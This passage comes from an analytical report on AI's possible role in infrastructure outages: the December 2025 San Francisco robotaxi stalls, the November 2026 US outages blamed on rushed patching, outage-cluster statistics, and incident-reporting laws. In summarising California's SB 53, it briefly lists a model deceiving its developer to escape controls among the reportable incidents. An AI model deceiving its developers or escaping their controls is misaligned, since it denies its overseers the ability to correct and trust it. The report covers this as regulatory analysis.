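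Such a delay could also hamper an investigation. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps customers' records by default might have ended long before anyone noticed. The police would still have had the message in their tip records, but nothing in the published wording would have shown that a machine wrote it.

### Comparing the incidents

The table shows the results of the four tests for each incident. A dash means a test does not apply, either because no AI system was involved or because no failure crossed between sectors.

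| Incident | Involvement of AI | Difference made by AI | Spread between sectors | Route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco taxis, December 2025 | Yes | Probable for the ambulance, unclear for the gridlock | Yes for the signals, probable for the ambulance | Probable for the ambulance |
| Wuhan taxis, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, compared with human drivers | Not shown | – |
| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | No | – | No | – |
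| Virginia data centres, July 2026 | No | – | No | – |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | No | – | Mainly common-mode | – |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | No, unless the definition is very broad | – | Probable | – |
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | Probable | Disputed | No | – |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, but without reported harm | No | – |

The blocked ambulance in San Francisco comes closest to a full example. The most useful missing record is the log of the car that blocked it. The log should show when and where the car stopped, whether it was facing a dark signal, and whether it had sent a confirmation request. It should also record when the request reached Waymo's staff and when they answered, which would distinguish a shortage of staff from a lost connection. The event would pass all four tests if the car had stopped at a dark signal and was waiting for an answer as the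 ambulance approached. It would not pass if the car had broken down for an unrelated reason, because the power cut would then not have led to the blockage.

The regulator may already have part of this record. Waymo has given the commission detailed data on the stops but claims the data are confidential, so the city cannot see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. The company also declined to give more detail at a public commission conference in January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city wants the data released, but mainly for planning. It told the commission that preparing for future emergencies matters more than "precise attribution". That is a reasonable priority for an emergency service, but it means that perhaps nobody with access to the evidence is trying to establish why that car stopped.

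## The November 2026 outages in the United States

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, four large computer failures disrupted email, air travel, banking and a classified government network in the United States. Within a week, people had blamed chance, hackers and artificial intelligence. Most of these explanations came before the detailed findings, which makes the outages a useful test of how people assign causes. The email and flight failures have since been traced to ordinary technical causes. Rushed fixes for software flaws that AI had found are still a plausible cause of the banking and government network failures, but nobody has published the records that would confirm this.

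### Six days of failures

*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reported that users around the world began to lose access to parts of Microsoft 365, including the Exchange email service and Copilot assistant, on Thursday 12 November. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours, and businesses, governments, schools and health-care providers had trouble communicating.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the next day, radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, describing this as a precaution in its *Nationwide Ground Stop* notice. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

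On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble seeing balances and making payments. Reports about Chase peaked at nearly 5,000 on Downdetector, a website where users log faults. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank logged fewer reports, according to *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026). Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reported that transactions were back to normal that evening.

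The fourth failure, on 17 November, hit the internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agency called it a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. On the same day, a faulty internal update at Apple disrupted iCloud and other services. Most lists of the cluster leave Apple out or mention it only in passing, which affects any calculation of how unusual the cluster was.

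### Coincidence, attack or rushed patches

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 18 November that there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the outages were connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told House lawmakers that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

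Many people suspected a cyberattack. The flight failure resembled a denial-of-service attack, because a flood of connection attempts had overwhelmed the FAA's network. Officials denied that there had been an attack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain there had not been one. None of the affected organisations called its outage an attack. They might have had reasons to hide one, but Microsoft and the FAA later gave detailed accounts of other causes. People had also feared an attack when an FAA system failure grounded flights in January 2023, and the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

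The third explanation came from the Washington Sun, which reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The Sun cited three unnamed people familiar with the private talks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, noted that The Next Web had not verified the report. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, then told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

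The spokesperson's statement may not be independent support. The Sun's sources were describing what banks and the NSA had told Congress, and Warner's office could have been relying on the same briefings. The briefings could still be right, since the banks and the NSA were in a position to know.

As the story spread, "AI caused the outages" could mean that attackers had used AI, that an AI agent had broken something, or that people had broken something while fixing flaws that AI had found. Officials denied the first claim, and Microsoft said on 13 November that AI agents were not responsible for its outage. The Sun's sources supported only the third claim, though people who read only the headlines might not have realised this.

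### What Microsoft found

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, published an explanation on 16 November. A fix in July had introduced a latent defect, one that is harmless until particular conditions arise, into the company's networking gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to Microsoft 365. In November, load surged while some server capacity was out of use, and the combination triggered the defect, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Requests piled up until the servers stopped responding.

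Neither change would have been enough alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten servers share 850 requests a second, or 85 each, and the defect stops any server that receives more than 100 a second. If one server is out for maintenance, the others get about 94 each. If the load instead rises to 950 while all ten are working, each gets 95. If both happen, nine servers share 950 requests and get about 106 each. When the first one stops, the other eight get about 119 each, so they soon stop too.

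Recovery was slow for a similar reason. Whenever a server came back, the waiting requests overwhelmed it again, as happened in the Amazon outage of October 2025.

In its fuller report of 20 November, Microsoft blamed a latent defect in Windows that was exposed by planned maintenance, peak demand and traffic redirected from the Teams messaging service. Endicott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a containment system also failed to limit the damage. Microsoft did not name AI or AI-driven patching as a cause.

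Lamanna described the July change only as a fix prepared for the gateway servers. If it repaired a security flaw that an AI system had found, then AI-driven patching would have contributed to the outage. That would still differ from the account people gave in November, because the harmful change was already four months old.

### What the FAA and its contractor found

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, has been replacing its copper lines with fibre. On 21 October, a technician tried and failed to install a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. When the technician returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line kept the device from being set up properly. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the technician forced the change through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the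 network with signals, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that equipment in Amarillo, Texas, was also involved and that the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

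In its statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) did not mention the technician and blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had compounded. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, disputes this account. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE says the device worked exactly as configured and is a bridge between old and new networks, not a router.

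These accounts are mostly consistent. A faulty line could have made the installation difficult, a forced installation could have started the flood, and an incompatibility could have let it grow. Bedford himself spoke of a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. Under the test for contributing causes described earlier, the line, the installation and the incompatibility could each count as a cause. The installer and the manufacturer have each stressed a cause for which the other is more responsible. The new device was not enough by itself, because 68 similar installations had caused no trouble.

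Neither L3Harris's statement nor the reports of Bedford's testimony mention AI or security patching. The work was part of a long-running programme that had already converted 3,700 lines and had 1,500 left. The technician may well have been under pressure, but nothing published connects that pressure to software flaws. Mullin's remark that new technology was overwhelming very old computer systems fits this outage much better than the Sun's explanation.

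### What is known about the banks and the NSA

Chase at first blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems. It said other banks were affected only in their transactions with Chase, and the Associated Press reported that Bank of America and Citigroup had no problems with their own services. The "bank outages" reported in the press were therefore mainly a failure at Chase that delayed payments at other banks.

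On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on the installation of AI-related security fixes in real time (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His bank had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding them. This gave him good reason to know about the pressure, but no special knowledge of what had gone wrong inside Chase.

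JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is a better source. On 5 December, he said that a software upgrade had failed because the bank made a mistake in carrying it out (Hong, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says JPMorgan's outage was its own mistake*). He added that most companies were changing their systems at ten times the previous pace, that staff were tired after six months of this, and that the public would read about more such failures.

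This is the strongest evidence so far that the rush to patch contributed to one of the four outages. However, in the remarks that Hong quotes, Dimon does not say that the failed upgrade was a security fix or addressed a flaw found by AI, and banks upgrade software for many reasons. The general pressure is also a convenient explanation for an embarrassing mistake, although Dimon did admit the mistake.

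No firmer explanation of the NSA outage has appeared. "Routine maintenance" is compatible with the Sun's report, because installing patches is maintenance, but it is equally compatible with replacing a cable. The network is classified, so a detailed account may never appear. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News on 24 November that nobody had "fully explained anything". That is still true of the NSA outage, though no longer of those at Microsoft and the FAA.

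Part of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The evidence is strongest that somebody was changing the system, weaker that the change was a security patch, and weakest that AI had found the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

| Outage | Change to the system | Security patch | Flaw found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Yes, a July fix and planned maintenance | Not established | Not established |
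| Flights, 13 November | Yes, an upgrade from copper to fibre | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Yes, a software upgrade | Reported second-hand, and suggested by Dimon's remarks | Reported second-hand |
| NSA, 17 November | Yes, routine maintenance | Reported second-hand | Reported second-hand |

All four outages involved a change, but this may not distinguish them from outages in other years. The 2023 flight failure followed contractors' work on files, the CrowdStrike crashes of 2024 followed an update, and a misconfigured router caused an FAA outage in 2009.

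### Whether one outage caused another

No published evidence suggests that any of the four outages caused another. Microsoft's failure came a day before the FAA's, but the trouble in El Dorado had begun three weeks earlier, and the faults Bedford described were in a fibre line and in how a device was installed. The bank's failure began inside its own systems. None of the accounts describes an email outage slowing a repair elsewhere, which would be escalation rather than a cascade.

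Some of the outages spread beyond the sector where they started. Microsoft's failure probably crossed into health care, because it disrupted communication at health-care providers, but published accounts do not show how this affected patients. The FAA's failure crossed from communications into transport if the network that a contractor runs for the FAA counts as communications, but stayed within transport if that network counts as part of the aviation system. The Chase failure spread to other banks' customers, but no one has reported that it spread outside finance.

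The evidence of AI-driven patching therefore concerns different outages from the ones that probably crossed sectors. Such patching is a plausible explanation for the outages at the banks and the NSA, but nobody has described a resulting failure in another sector. None of the four outages is yet a documented AI-mediated cross-sector cascade, even on a loose reading of "AI-mediated".

If the patching explanation is right for both JPMorgan and the NSA, the two outages had an unusual shared cause. A surge of patches makes a mistake more likely in each organisation, but it does not damage both directly, as a burst water main does when it floods two cables. Each outage would also need its own explanation, because someone in each organisation would still have to make a mistake. Officials could therefore be right to call the causes distinct, and Warner could also be right to blame AI. Rubio came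 close to holding both views when he denied any connection between the outages and then said that patching can cause a "short-term disruption" in how a company's systems work.

Whether such an outage should count as AI-mediated depends on what the AI system did. Under the strict reading adopted earlier, an outage caused by a bad repair does not count if the tool correctly reported the flaw. It would count if the tool exaggerated the flaw's danger, or recommended hundreds of changes at once without warning what they might break. Forlini raises these possibilities, and nobody outside the organisations can rule them out. An investigator would need the change record for the failed upgrade, the report that prompted it, and the tool's recommendation, which no standing body is responsible for collecting.

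The comparison with a world without AI also depends on who would lack the tools for finding flaws. If no one had them, there would be no rush to patch and perhaps fewer failed upgrades. But if only defenders lacked them, attackers could exploit unrepaired flaws. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. On this view, AI-driven patching could cause some outages while preventing worse ones, and a count of outages would not include those it prevented.

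### How strong the pressure to patch was

According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Lichtenberg cites, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. October accounted for 17,049 of them, nearly four times as many as in October 2025.

The number of patches grew even faster at some companies. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly twenty times as many as in the previous November, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Banks were already struggling with the load before the outages. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reported the extra hiring on 15 October, a month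 before Chase's upgrade failed.

Operators also have less time to test patches. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw a median of 80 days after its publication, compared with 120 days the year before. Some attacks come much sooner. CrowdStrike found that when attackers used publicly available demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's release.

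There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, records of published flaws do not show who or what found them, so nobody can calculate AI's share of the increase directly. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI is responsible for most of it, while IBM, which counted a 578% rise in disclosures across four major software groups, cautioned that its data do not establish a causal link. Second, the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair has grown much less than the total, so the workload of companies that patched only those flaws may not have risen much.

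The pace of change inside each organisation is a more direct measure, but there is little evidence of it beyond Dimon's estimate of a tenfold increase. Dimon inferred that errors would also rise tenfold, all else being equal. But the risk of each change may not stay the same. Tired staff and shorter tests would raise it, whereas a small security patch may be less risky than the average upgrade. Checking this inference would require a bank to publish how many changes it made each month and how many failed.

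### How surprising four outages in six days would be

Large outages also happen in ordinary times, and some will fall close together by chance. A Poisson model gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. Like the rule of three, it assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady average rate.

If the United States has two major outages a month, a six-day period contains 0.4 on average, and the chance of exactly *k* outages is e^(−0.4) × 0.4^*k*/*k*!. This gives 67.0% for no outages, 26.8% for one, 5.4% for two and 0.7% for three. The chance of four or more is about 0.08%, or roughly one in 1,300.

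That figure understates the chance of a coincidence because it applies to a six-day window chosen in advance. People singled out 12 to 17 November because of the outages, and would have noticed a similar cluster in March. A year contains about 61 separate six-day windows, and the chance that at least one of them has four or more outages is 1 − (1 − 0.00078)^61, or about 5%.

| Major outages a month, on average | Chance of four or more in a given six days | Chance of this in at least one of a year's 61 windows |
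|---|---|---|
| One | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| Two | 0.08% | 5% |
| Four | 0.9% | 43% |
| Six | 3.4% | 88% |

Counting in separate windows also misses clusters that cross a boundary. If one window ended on 14 November, two of the outages would fall in it and the other two in the next. Counting every run of six consecutive days raises the yearly chance of a cluster to roughly 11% at two outages a month, and to about two-thirds at four a month.

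The result is just as sensitive to what counts as a major outage. If Apple's failure is included, there were five in six days, and at a rate of two a month, the yearly chance of such a cluster over separate windows falls from 5% to 0.4%. If the NSA's is excluded instead, there were three, and the chance rises to 38%. There is a case for excluding the NSA's, because a brief fault in an internal government network might have got little attention in a quieter week. After three days of headlines about failing computers, reporters were looking for more, and that attention can add to the number of outages counted in a cluster.

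A steady rate of outages is also doubtful. Microsoft releases many fixes in monthly batches, so outages caused by patching would tend to cluster even if the organisations were unconnected. This would make clusters more common than the table suggests.

Under the model, coincidence and patching can both help explain the cluster, though the public debate treated them as alternatives. If the rush to patch doubled the normal rate of outages from two a month to four, a cluster like November's became about nine times as likely, even though the outages were still independent of one another. But an analyst who saw only the cluster could not tell whether patching had raised the rate to four a month or it had been four all along. The findings on individual outages are more informative because they already show that the flight failure had another cause, which no calculation about clusters could have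 shown.

Base rates sometimes exist for narrow categories of outage. The Associated Press reported that the November halt was only the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years. For major outages in general, the closest figure in the older records is the 125 serious British incidents that the TNO database drew from about six years of news reports, or nearly two a month. At a similar rate per person, four in six days would be unremarkable in the United States, which has about five times as many people. But few of the British incidents can have been as large as the grounding of a whole country's flights, and they date from before most companies rented their computing from a handful of cloud providers. Tangermann listed six large outages in the first half of November 2026 and the days just after, but using that list as the base rate would be circular because it was compiled in response to the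 cluster. Choosing between two a month and four would require a count of American outages from before November that used a single definition, and nobody had kept one.

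## What regulators and incident databases record

Nobody had a single count of American outages, partly because lawmakers wrote each reporting requirement for one sector or one kind of threat. If a failure crosses sectors, separate agencies receive separate reports, with nothing to link them.

An event can also drop out of the record earlier if it is too small to report, if it fits none of the categories on the form, or if the operator doesn't know that an AI system contributed. If a power company and a water company each report 60% of their failures, independently of each other, both failures in a cascade from power to water will be on file only 36% of the time. If the power company mentions the AI system's role in one report out of ten, both failures and that role will be on file in about one case in 28.

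### The main reporting duties in December 2026

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Covers AI? | Covers effects in other sectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form OE-417 (US electricity) | For example, deliberately disconnecting 100 megawatts of demand | One hour for the most urgent events, full account within 72 hours | Department of Energy, which publishes only basic facts | No | Yes, in the unpublished narrative |
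| NERC event report (North American electricity) | Similar to OE-417 | 24 hours or the end of the next business day | NERC | No | No |
| FCC outage report (US telecoms) | At least 30 minutes and 900,000 lost user-minutes | Two hours for most carriers, final report within 30 days | Federal Communications Commission, in confidence | No | Only emergency calls, and power failure as a cause |
| CIRCIA (US, all sectors) | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Rule not final | Rule not final |
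| NIS2 (EU, most sectors) | Severe disruption or considerable harm, actual or possible | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | National authority or cyber response team | No | Effects in other countries only |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | A serious incident caused by a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or two for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes | Not in the Act itself |
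| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" at a developer of very large AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Yes | No |

The electricity form has tick-boxes for causes such as weather, equipment failure, operator action and cyber events, but none for AI. Companies are instructed to mention any other critical infrastructure that lost service. This is the closest the American forms come to recording a cross-sector cascade, but the Department of Energy withholds that part of the report. NERC accepts a copy of the same form. Its staff also study some events in more depth and publish anonymised lessons, though companies take part voluntarily.

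The telecoms reports probably contain many failures that crossed from energy into communications, because carriers can select a loss of mains power as the cause. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published these reports until 2004, when it made them confidential after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) argued that they could help attackers choose targets. Some state and federal agencies can now read them, but independent researchers can't.

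The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would bring reports from every sector to one agency, CISA. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

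CIRCIA would still miss most accidents. The law defines an incident as something that endangers a computer system or its data "without lawful authority", and a utility has lawful authority to run its own forecasting model, even if the model is badly wrong. CISA's new voluntary form, released on 9 November, has the same emphasis. According to Mascellino, companies indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat.

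The EU's NIS2 directive covers accidents as well as attacks. Operators must say early on whether an incident could affect other countries, and the final report must describe the root cause, so an operator that knew about an AI error could mention it. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive, requires operators to report significant disruptions within 24 hours. It also requires them to assess in advance how far they and other sectors depend on each other. A national authority that compared those assessments with incident reports could reconstruct some cascades.

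### Laws written for AI

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act places the duty to report incidents on the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, which can usually explain what went wrong better than the operator can. The supplier must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Few other reporting rules protect the evidence that investigators of an AI failure would need most.

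The clause on critical infrastructure, however, covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as contaminated water, records that nobody can restore, and a substation that will take years to replace. A blackout that ends the next day would not qualify, however many people it affected. The clause would probably not have applied to the Iberian blackout of 2025, even if an AI system had caused it.

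Even an irreversible disruption may be exempt from reporting under the AI Act. Under Article 73, suppliers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission extends this exemption to AI used in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because NIS2 and CER already cover those sectors. In an example from its guidance, a supplier would have to report an AI system that cuts power to low-income areas more often than to others, because this is discrimination. On this reading, the supplier would not have to report a blackout under the AI Act if it affected all areas equally.

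That reading is open to challenge. The Act exempts suppliers that have equivalent duties themselves, and a software firm that sells forecasts to a grid operator may have none. An earlier passage of the draft also treats some infrastructure failures reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket exemption. If the blanket exemption stands, the remaining reports will come from operators, under laws that do not require them to mention AI.

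In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the postponed provisions. They include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Until the classification rules apply, suppliers can argue that the reporting duty covers no systems.

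The same regulation changed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether infrastructure AI counts as high-risk. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Software intended only to improve performance or efficiency does not have a safety purpose. A supplier could therefore argue that a demand forecast is only an efficiency tool, while a regulator could argue that it is a safety component because a bad forecast on a freezing night endangers people.

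California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report certain incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model that gives a grid operator an ordinary wrong answer fits none of these descriptions, even if a blackout follows. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries of the reports.

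### One power cut on several forms

To see what these duties would capture, suppose the AI system's low forecast forces the grid operator to disconnect three districts at 7 p.m., cutting 300 megawatts of demand. One of the districts contains the pumping station that fills a town's water tower.

In the United States, the operator would have to file Form OE-417 by 8 p.m. It would tick the box for deliberate disconnection and send NERC a copy. The water tower would still be nearly full, so there would be no effect on the water supply for the operator to report.

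At 2 a.m. the taps run dry. The water company would normally alert the state's drinking-water regulator and tell customers to boil their water once the supply returned. If phone masts in the three districts had run out of battery power, the mobile company might also have to report to the FCC. An outage of three hours for 5,000 users would be just large enough to require a report. Each company would give the power cut as the cause.

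The power company's full account would be due three days after the event. It could mention the pumping station if the water company had told the power company by then what happened. Nobody would file a cyber incident report, because there was no attack, and the forecast's supplier would not file a report of any kind.

An official who compared the reports could establish that the failure spread from energy to water, but the reports go to different agencies and share no event number. No form has a field for what produced the forecast, whether staff adjusted it, or what the older model would have predicted, so the official could not use the reports to apply the tests for involvement and difference. In New York, the new inventory of utilities' AI uses would at least show that the company had an AI forecasting system.

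In the EU, the grid operator and the water company would each report the disruption under CER, and possibly under NIS2. From December 2027, the forecast's supplier might also have to report it under the AI Act, but not under the infrastructure clause, because the water supply was restored. If someone died, the supplier would have to report the death within ten days, unless the exemption also covers deaths, as the draft guidance implies.

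### Databases built from news

Public databases of AI incidents use a broader definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts any disruption of critical infrastructure that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. The disruption must be irreversible only for an incident to be classed as "serious". The town's dry taps would count as an incident under this definition.

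The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. The AI Incident Database, which includes an account of Amazon's disputed December 2025 outage, relies on people to submit published reports and editors to group those about the same event. An incident usually has to be reported publicly before either database can include it. Most entries concern harms the public can see, such as deepfakes, scams and chatbot errors, and the best-documented infrastructure entries tend to involve self-driving cars.

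News coverage is a poor way to find failures inside control rooms. Bystanders can film a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, but only a few people at a utility would know that a forecast was 600 megawatts too low. Reporters covering the resulting power cut would probably attribute it to the cold. The databases are also more likely to include incidents that were reported in English or involved famous companies, so a failure at a small water company in Poland is less likely to appear than one at Amazon.

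News reports can also produce false positives. In November 2026, many headlines attributed outages to AI before anyone had published a technical explanation, and an automated monitor may count such articles. A rise in entries can therefore mean that AI failed more often, that companies used it more, or that journalists became more interested in it.

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, labelled some early entries in the AI Incident Database with the infrastructure sectors that were harmed. The labels make relevant cases easier to find, but like the sector counts on ENISA's dashboard, they do not show whether one sector's failure caused another's.

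### What auditors and financial regulators found

Governments have tried to assess the risk without waiting for incidents. A 2023 US executive order required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess that sector's AI risks by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments in December 2024.

All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the damage it would do. Without that measurement, the agencies could not properly match safeguards to risks. The agencies told GAO they had only 90 days, and GAO also blamed incomplete guidance from DHS. GAO recommended better guidance, and DHS agreed.

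President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, ending the requirement to repeat the assessments every year. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed a new centre where infrastructure operators would share information about AI security threats. The centre could spread warnings about attacks but would not replace estimates of how often AI systems fail by accident. Pendleton and colleagues concluded in December 2026 that American infrastructure was still adopting AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

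Finance has more detailed reporting rules than most sectors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major computer failures on a standard template. Even so, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and had trouble judging how critical an AI service was to a bank.

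The FSB was especially concerned that many firms depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. This matters for cascades because an electricity company or a hospital may use the same suppliers. A financial regulator can ask banks which AI models they use, but it usually has no power to ask a hospital. Each regulator could therefore correctly measure its own sector's dependence on a supplier while no one measures the total across sectors.

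Because there is so little official data, a commercial forecast has attracted attention. In February, Gartner, a firm that sells technology advice, published *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), which predicts this will happen by 2028. Its example is a power grid in which a misconfigured model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. The mechanism is plausible, but the announcement contains no probability, data or method, and refers readers to a report for clients.

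Gartner's forecast implies roughly one shutdown per country every 24 years. This assumes that "will" means a 90% chance by the end of 2028, that shutdowns occur independently at a steady rate, and that only the G20's 19 member countries count, not the European Union or the African Union. If Gartner meant before the start of 2028, the figure is about every 16 years. Neither rate is absurd, and the record of AI in infrastructure is too short to rule either out. But Gartner does not say how large or long a shutdown must be to count, and showing that a misconfigured AI system had caused a blackout would require records that most operators do not have to report.

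### Who can investigate across sectors

Investigators can reconstruct a cross-sector failure when they have access to both sectors. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas reduced gas supplies to power stations. The resulting power cuts stopped some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. Staff of NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates parts of both industries, described this loop in a joint report nine months later. Neither body has similar powers over water companies, hospitals or firms that sell AI.

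The National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence and has investigated crashes involving automated driving. Its authority mainly covers transport, including pipelines. It could investigate why a driverless car blocked an ambulance, but a full inquiry into the San Francisco power cut would also need an energy regulator.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board was less restricted by sector. It was created under a 2021 executive order and brought together government officials and industry experts to review major cyber incidents. In one of its three reports, the board explained how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email in 2023 by exploiting failures at Microsoft. On 20 January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies.

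A revived board would need a broader remit to help with cascades that pass through AI systems. The old one dealt with cyber incidents and had no power to compel companies to provide evidence. It could have examined an attack on an AI forecasting system, but probably not a forecast that was wrong by accident.

### The case for joint reporting, and the objections

The most ambitious remedy is a single report that every relevant agency can read. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed one entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and CER. In the United States, CIRCIA was partly meant to do the same for cyber incidents.

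Companies object first to the cost of reporting. In 2023, DHS counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. A single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations and, over 11 years, produce about 210,000 reports and cost industry $1.4 billion. That is about $6,700 a report, including the cost of learning the rules.

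Companies also warned that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But a high threshold would exclude the near misses that show changes in risk sooner. The government has promised less duplication, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

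The need for secrecy is a harder problem. A database showing which substation feeds which pumping station would be valuable to an attacker, and the more sectors it covered, the more damage a leak could do. Regulators could keep the details secret and publish only totals, as the EU does with anonymised summaries of NIS2 reports. Outside researchers would then learn how many cascades officials had found, but could not check whether each one was a cascade.

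A company may also fear that admitting an AI error will help customers sue it. CIRCIA addresses this by barring the use of reports filed under it as evidence in court, although customers could still obtain the underlying records. Companies value such protection. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that in November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a law that shields companies from some lawsuits over the cyber threat information they share.

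Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Those who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme has collected a very large number of reports of near misses, but like voluntary reports of drug side effects, they are a poor guide to how common each problem is.

These objections apply more strongly to a new duty covering hundreds of thousands of organisations than to small additions to forms that operators already file. Such additions could include an event number shared between sectors and a question on whether an AI system's output influenced the decisions that led to the failure. Many operators would have to answer "unknown", but regulators could still use those answers to count how often companies could not tell, after a serious failure, whether AI had played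 a part.

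## Laboratory experiments on the separate links of a chain

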